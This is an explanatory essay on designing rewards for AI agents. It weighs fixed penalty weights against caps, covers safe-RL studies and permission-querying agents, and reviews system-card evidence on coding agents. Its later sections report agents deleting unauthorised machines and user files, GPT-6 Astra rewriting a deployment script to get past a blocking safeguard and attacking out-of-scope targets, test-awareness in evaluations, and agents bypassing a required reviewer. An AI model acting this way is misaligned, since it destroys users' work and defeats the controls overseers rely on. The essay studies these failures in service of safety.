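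The more useful comparisons use only the first round. When Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot on workers' single overall preferences between the same answers, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. That comparison changes both the feedback and the training method. To test the multiplier alone, they kept the two scoring models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost, trying 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting answers with those of the original model. The lowest two and highest three weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the multiplier.

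This is fairly good evidence for adjusting the weight during training, but weaker evidence for caps in general. If the multiplier settled at some value, a fixed weight of that value would in theory make the same final policy the best, or tied for best, so the benefit probably came from changing the weight along the way. The multiplier could penalise harmful answers heavily early on and less once they were rare, so training didn't keep sacrificing helpfulness for safety the chatbot already had. The search over fixed weights was also coarse, with only seven tried and none between 2 and 5.

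The cap needed tuning too. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. A cost of −3 is a point on a learned model's scale, so it has no plain meaning to a household, unlike a cap of one dirty rug in four trips.

Harmful text is also only a partial stand-in for the side effects of actions. A chatbot can nearly always avoid harm by refusing, and each answer in these experiments stood alone. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file changes what it has to work with next, and stopping halfway through a job may leave things worse than finishing or never starting. A multiplier that works on single answers may therefore not work as well on long jobs where damage builds up.

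### When the average looks safe

An average can meet a cap while some individual answers are dangerous. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a cap of zero even though the second answer is harmful. The same thing would happen with the robot if its learned penalty gave very careful trips a negative score, because a few of those trips could offset one that ruined a rug.

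Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so safe answers can no longer cancel out harmful ones. It trains safe answers only for helpfulness and penalizes only unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises while unsafe answers remain, up to a fixed limit, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and on a newer 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives results on one set of test prompts, with costs estimated by a learned cost model. The last column gives GPT-4's verdicts on a different selection of prompts.

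| Model and method | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Alpaca-7B results show that an average cost can miss large differences in safety. Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, both far below the cap, yet 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. RePO was also slightly more helpful than the original model. But the cost model used for the first two columns had guided the training too, and GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

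RePO is stronger evidence against averaged caps than against weighted sums. Once its weight reaches the limit, the algorithm essentially subtracts a fixed multiple of a better-designed penalty, and a designer using an ordinary weighted sum could make the same change to the penalty. The box-pushing robot's penalty wouldn't need the change, because a clean trip has a penalty of 0 and can't offset a dirty one.

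Another difficulty is that a designer can only estimate the average from a sample, which may look safe by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside before training. They train the chatbot against a deliberately strict version of the cap, then test it on the prompts they set aside by calculating an upper bound on its average cost:

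upper bound = sample mean + t × s / √m

where m is the number of test answers, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on how confident the designer wants to be. If the bound is above the cap, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot.

For the robot, suppose the cap is one dirty rug in four trips, or 0.25, and the designer wants 90% confidence. If the robot dirties the rug on 20 of 100 test trips, the mean is 0.20 but the upper bound is about 0.252, so the robot fails. With 19 dirty rugs, the bound is about 0.241 and the robot passes. The designer gives up some speed for protection against a lucky sample.

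In 30 trials with a small model and 90% confidence, the method never returned an unsafe chatbot. A method that failed 10% of the time would have had about a 4% chance of doing the same, so the result is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't show that the true failure rate is close to zero. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five caps of increasing strictness. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran only one trial at each cap. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated their chatbot more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 and less helpful on 30.

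The guarantee covers the average cost assigned by the learned cost model, and it assumes that users' prompts don't change. It therefore doesn't prevent safety compensation, or help if impatient trainers have distorted the penalty. The final test doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so a designer who prefers a fixed weight can use it too.

### Rewarding care only when the task succeeds

In newer experiments, Liu and colleagues compared changing a weight with setting a priority. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model first learned to keep its answers short, because that was much easier than getting them right, and its accuracy suffered.

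Lowering the weight on length did not reliably help. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. That share rose clearly only at 0.25. The researchers then rewarded brevity only when the answer was also correct, which is close to a ranking with a threshold.

| Training | Correct on AIME | Over the limit |
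|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, brevity counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, brevity counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the original model's accuracy, and it still shortened most of the overlong answers. With the condition in place, the weights also had more predictable effects, and lowering the weight on brevity steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

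Under the same condition, the robot would earn 1 for delivering the box and another 1 for a clean rug only if the delivery succeeded. A clean delivery would score 2, a dirty delivery 1 and doing nothing 0, so careless work would no longer tie with no work. But a failed delivery would also score 0, whether or not the robot dirtied the rug. Ignoring length when an answer is wrong hardly matters, because a wrong answer is useless at any length, but a failed job can still ruin a rug or delete a database.

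A weighted sum can handle both problems here. If delivery earns 2 points and a dirty rug always loses 1, a clean delivery scores 2, a dirty delivery 1, a clean failure 0 and a dirty failure −1. The designer only has to halve the rug's weight relative to delivery. It is less certain that the robot will learn the right behaviour from these scores, because it may fall into the inaction trap before it learns to deliver the box.

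### When a well-tuned weight is enough

A weight is the natural choice when the trainer has an exchange rate in mind and the penalty is accurate. If she would accept six extra steps to avoid a penalty of 5, a weight of 1.2 gives her the route she wants in every room. The robot goes around the rug when the detour adds 4 steps and crosses it when the detour adds 10. Unlike a robot with slack, it also ignores a speck with a penalty of 0.05. A cap on the share of dirty rugs would suit her less well, because the same cap implies a different exchange rate in a house with longer detours.

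Capping makes more sense when the requirement is itself a limit, such as a delivery deadline or a cleaner's weekly hours. It also matters more when the penalty may be wrong, since a weighted sum did poorly with a learned penalty in the box-pushing experiments.

The choice also depends on how much computation training takes. A designer can try twenty weights on a small simulated robot in an afternoon and keep the best. With a large language model, each weight may require a separate training run. A multiplier that adjusts itself can avoid most of these runs, although someone still has to choose the cap.

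If a single accident would be unacceptable, a designer shouldn't rely on a weighted sum or on a cap on the average, since both allow rare disasters in exchange for good results elsewhere. She needs a penalty that safe behaviour can't offset, and a pre-release test that measures the worst outcomes as well as the average.

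## Whether the task or the side effects should come first

A designer who ranks the objectives still has to decide which one takes priority when they conflict. In the room with the rug, the order doesn't matter with a slack of 4, because the robot takes route 2 either way. The order matters when the clean route is much longer, because a robot that puts side effects first will still take that route.

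### What each order assumes about the damage

Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first because a user may prefer the side effects they consider, such as a dirty rug, to a long delay. They also object that an agent that refuses to cause any damage has to stop working whenever damage is unavoidable, even if its user would rather it finished the job with as little damage as possible.

The case for putting side effects first is that some of them can't be undone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, treats effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse as a special concern. One of its environments is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again.

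With an irreplaceable object, the robot's two possible mistakes are very unequal. If it goes around a rug that nobody cares about, it wastes 4 steps, and the trainer can correct it before the next trip. If it drags a box over an heirloom, no correction will bring the heirloom back. Let p be the probability that crossing would do damage, and d the number of extra steps the trainer would accept to prevent that damage. The detour is worth taking if

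p × d > 4

p has to be above 67% for an ordinary rug with d at 6, but only above 0.4% for an heirloom with d at 1,000.

A designer who knew p and d could use this formula and wouldn't need a ranking. If the designer knows only that d is very large, putting side effects first is a rough substitute for the formula. If d is known to be small, the task can come first. The same house can contain both kinds of object, so the designer could rank protecting the heirloom above the task and protecting the doormat below it.

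### Locking everything until the user says otherwise

The strictest way to put side effects first is to forbid every change that might be unwelcome. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent stays off the carpet until it has permission, describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. The agent sorts these into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked.

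The agent then looks for the best plan that changes only free features. If x(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted, the problem is to

maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The robot can't buy its way out of this restriction by saving enough steps, as it could with a penalty.

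The safe plan may be needlessly slow, so the agent can ask the user for permission to change something. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the agent has to turn off a switch, and the alternatives to crossing the carpet involve opening a door and either moving a box or walking around several. The room also contains another box and another door that no good plan involves, and the agent shouldn't waste the user's time asking about those. To find what to ask about, it plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, notes which ones the plan changes, treats some of those as off-limits and plans again. It stops when it has tried every combination and found no new features.

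If the agent may ask only one question, about a few features at once, it works out the most it could lose, across all possible answers, by asking each question instead of a different one. It then picks the question for which this worst-case loss is smallest. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms with ten carpets each, and their algorithm found this question without comparing every possible one. A greedy shortcut often did as well when the agent could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse as that number grew.

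The box-pushing robot would start with route 2 as its safe plan and ask about the rug only to save 4 steps. The problem would be harder if every route changed something. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers that case. Its robot keeps asking until it has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. A safe plan must also reach the goal, so the robot can't fall into the inaction trap of satisfying the rules by standing still.

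The order of the questions affects how many the robot needs to ask. Suppose it has to open a door and then either cross a rug or move a lamp. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow it to open the door, and a 60% chance for each of the other two. If the robot asks about the door first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out the task. If it starts with the rug or the lamp, which the user is more likely to allow, it needs 2.24. The probabilities and averages come from an example by Zhang and colleagues, who designed their algorithm to favour questions whose answers could end the process early.

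However, a yes-or-no permission can't express a trade-off. If the trainer would accept up to six extra steps to keep the rug clean, she would forbid dirtying it in a room where the detour adds 4 steps but permit it in one where the detour adds 10, so she would have to answer separately for each room.

The method also requires the robot to know which features its actions will change. If its model leaves out the rug, it can't lock the rug. If the floor is slippery, every route may carry a small risk to the rug, so an absolute lock would rule out every plan. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the absolute lock with a limit on how often the robot can expect to enter a forbidden state.

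### Bottles that break and bottles that don't

Some changes are acceptable if the agent reverses them. A household may not mind a robot opening a door as long as it closes the door afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues allow for permissions of this kind. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) build this idea into the side-effect penalty itself. Their agent gets no feedback about what people mind. It calculates a score, called a potential, from the state of its surroundings, and its side-effect reward is based on changes in that score. Without discounting, an agent that disturbs something and then puts it back gets a total side-effect reward of zero.

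An earlier study compared an ordinary agent with agents that used various rules based on ranking the two objectives. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) reused its four test environments. In two of them, the agent has to carry two bottles along a corridor. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile, so in a corridor three tiles long it will drop a bottle on about 27% of such trips.

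An agent that puts speed first will carry both bottles at once. If the bottles can break, an agent that puts side effects first should carry them one at a time, even though this means walking the corridor three times. If they can't break, it can pick up whatever it drops, so carrying both does little harm. Whether the task or the side effects come first therefore matters much more when the damage is permanent.

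Smith and colleagues call a rule that puts side effects first, with a threshold, the state of the art among earlier rules. This is some evidence for that order, but the tests used four tiny environments designed to lead agents into causing damage. The opposite order could do better in an environment where side effects are harmless and detours are long.

Vamplew and colleagues also found that rules of this kind can work badly when the agent's estimates contain errors. Suppose a robot that strictly puts side effects first has two routes without side effects, one of 14 steps and one of 30. If it wrongly estimates a penalty of 0.01 for the shorter route and 0 for the longer one, it takes 16 unnecessary steps. A threshold that allows small penalties would prevent this mistake, but an equally small error near the threshold could still change the robot's choice.

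Smith and colleagues tried to avoid choosing an order by giving large losses extra weight. In their most successful version, a gain of x counts as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x counts as 1 − eˣ, so one very bad result outweighs several slightly bad ones. On the breakable bottles task, an agent using this formula learned faster than one that put side effects first.

But the choice of units can implicitly rank the task above the side effects, or the reverse. Suppose a dirty rug counts as a loss of 5. If the designer measures time in steps, routes 1 and 2 are losses of 10 and 14, which the formula turns into about −22,000 and −1.2 million. The rug adds only −147 to route 1, so the robot crosses it. If the designer measures time in minutes, with ten steps to the minute, the totals are about −149 for route 1 and −3 for route 2, so the robot goes around. Smith and colleagues include scaling factors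 that could correct for this, but someone has to choose their values.

### Coding agents and other people's files

Coding agents face the same choice with files that may have no backup. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete work. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions to its command-line tool so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

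That training targeted a specific kind of damage OpenAI had already seen. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a test in which the agent had to complete a job without overwriting changes planted in its workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, scored 0.83 for leaving the changes alone, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 for doing the job correctly while leaving the changes alone. OpenAI had used extra prompts urging caution with earlier models and dropped them for GPT-5.6, so the lower avoidance score doesn't necessarily mean the training was less effective.

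Luna, the smallest of the new models, scored 0.73 for avoidance and 0.32 for the combined measure. It did worse at both finishing jobs and avoiding damage, whereas we might expect a model that finished fewer jobs to do less damage if the two aims were strongly opposed.

OpenAI also simulated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in coding sessions of the company's employees, starting both models from the same points. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although these remained rare. In real internal use, one user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work might have been lost.

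The user had in effect unlocked three machines, and the agent treated three more as unlocked. OpenAI describes a general tendency to assume an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly forbidden it, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues' agent assumes.

The simulation shows that the two models behaved differently, but not why. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings partly explains the difference, and it has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. Saying that training had put the task first would be a further guess, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways. OpenAI advised supervising the agent, particularly during long jobs.

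After the release, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and, according to Techzine, entire production databases. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the team had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions mostly happened when the agent had full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent tried to change HOME, a setting that normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

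Putting side effects first would probably not have prevented the file deletion, because the agent apparently misjudged what its command would do. That ranking helps only when the agent expects the damage. A sandbox can block a command even when the agent is wrong about its effects. OpenAI's remedies were partly of this kind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission settings.

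OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports better results. OpenAI tested the models in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy (instructions on when the agent must get the user's approval). It also ran another simulation of its employees' coding sessions.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
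| Unwanted outcomes, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unwanted outcomes, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive actions, no confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Severe flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The policy eliminated Sol's destructive actions in these tests without retraining, which supports asking before doing something risky. But these rates measure only unwanted outcomes, so they don't show how much work the agents left unfinished or how often they interrupted the user unnecessarily.

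Astra's improvement is harder to explain. OpenAI changed everything from the early training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, where it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and it doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test, since its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

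Astra still sometimes put the task first. A user asked it to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code, and a safeguard blocked the deployment. Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again.

Agents seem to respect limits much more reliably when the limits are stated than when they have to infer them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

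### How far the objectives really conflict

An agent has to sacrifice one objective for the other only if no available action serves both. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests what happens when such an action exists but the agent may not find it. In its example, Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns. She is supposed to send the request to a reviewer, who is unavailable. Bob has no instructions to help her and gains nothing by it, but he can edit the file. If he does, he may break a service that Dave owns, and Dave isn't there to object.

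The researchers call such unreviewed help a favour. They distinguish avoidable cases, in which Bob can help Alice either safely or harmfully, from conflicting ones, in which every way of helping her does harm. Language models played Alice and Bob on a set of small software projects called FavorBench. In the tasks with a trap, the obvious change broke something belonging to an absent team, but a safe alternative always existed, so all the harm was avoidable.

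In one experiment, the researchers ran 200 of these tasks under each of four conditions, using GPT-6 Luna for both agents. With no intervention, Bob did the favour in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of the favours were harmful. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the harmful share to 24.1%, but Bob also helped less often, in 70.5% of tasks. The other two conditions gave the agents feedback about damage from earlier changes. When something broke, raw feedback listed all recently edited files, while causal feedback identified the code at fault. With causal feedback, the harmful share fell to 20.7% and Bob helped in 87% of tasks.

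Those harm rates are percentages of the favours, and the number of favours also changed, so the comparison is clearer in numbers of tasks.

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty and causal feedback left almost the same number of harmful favours, 34 and 36, and differed mainly in how many safe favours Bob did. Even with the penalty, he did 20 more safe favours than before, so he was partly replacing harmful help with safe help. The penalty reduced the total from 155 to 141, a fall small enough to be due to chance. The gap between 141 with the penalty and 174 with causal feedback is more convincing, though it comes from a single model and only 20 series of tasks per condition.

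This is probably because the agent can learn from a penalty that its help was harmful, but not which change to avoid. It can then avoid the penalty by helping less, as Composer did when it made fewer edits and asked questions instead. The agent can find the safe alternative more easily if the feedback identifies the faulty code. The equivalent for the robot would be learning that the rug was the problem, not just that route 3 was bad.

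A strict lock had a much bigger downside. In a separate test, the researchers told the agents to edit only what their own tasks required. Bob stopped doing favours and still finished his own work, but Alice's tasks nearly always depended on his help. She was stuck when the reviewer was unavailable, even if a harmless change would have been enough. A rule that allowed such help only after a reliable safety check would avoid this. The researchers did not test such a rule, and they doubt that a reliable check would be available in practice.

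More help also had a drawback, because every favour bypassed the reviewer. Causal feedback raised the number of unreviewed changes from 155 to 174, so by that measure it made the agents' behaviour worse. An organisation that cares about the review itself, as well as about broken services, would prefer the strict rule.

In FavorBench and in OpenAI's office tests, the agent always had a safe way to finish the task. These experiments suggest that much of the apparent conflict comes from agents failing to find or choose the safe option, but they can't show which objective should come first when there is no safe option. If every change that helped Alice also broke Dave's service, better feedback would only show Bob what he was about to break. He could reasonably go ahead if Dave's team could restore the service in a minute, but he should wait for the reviewer if the change would erase their data.
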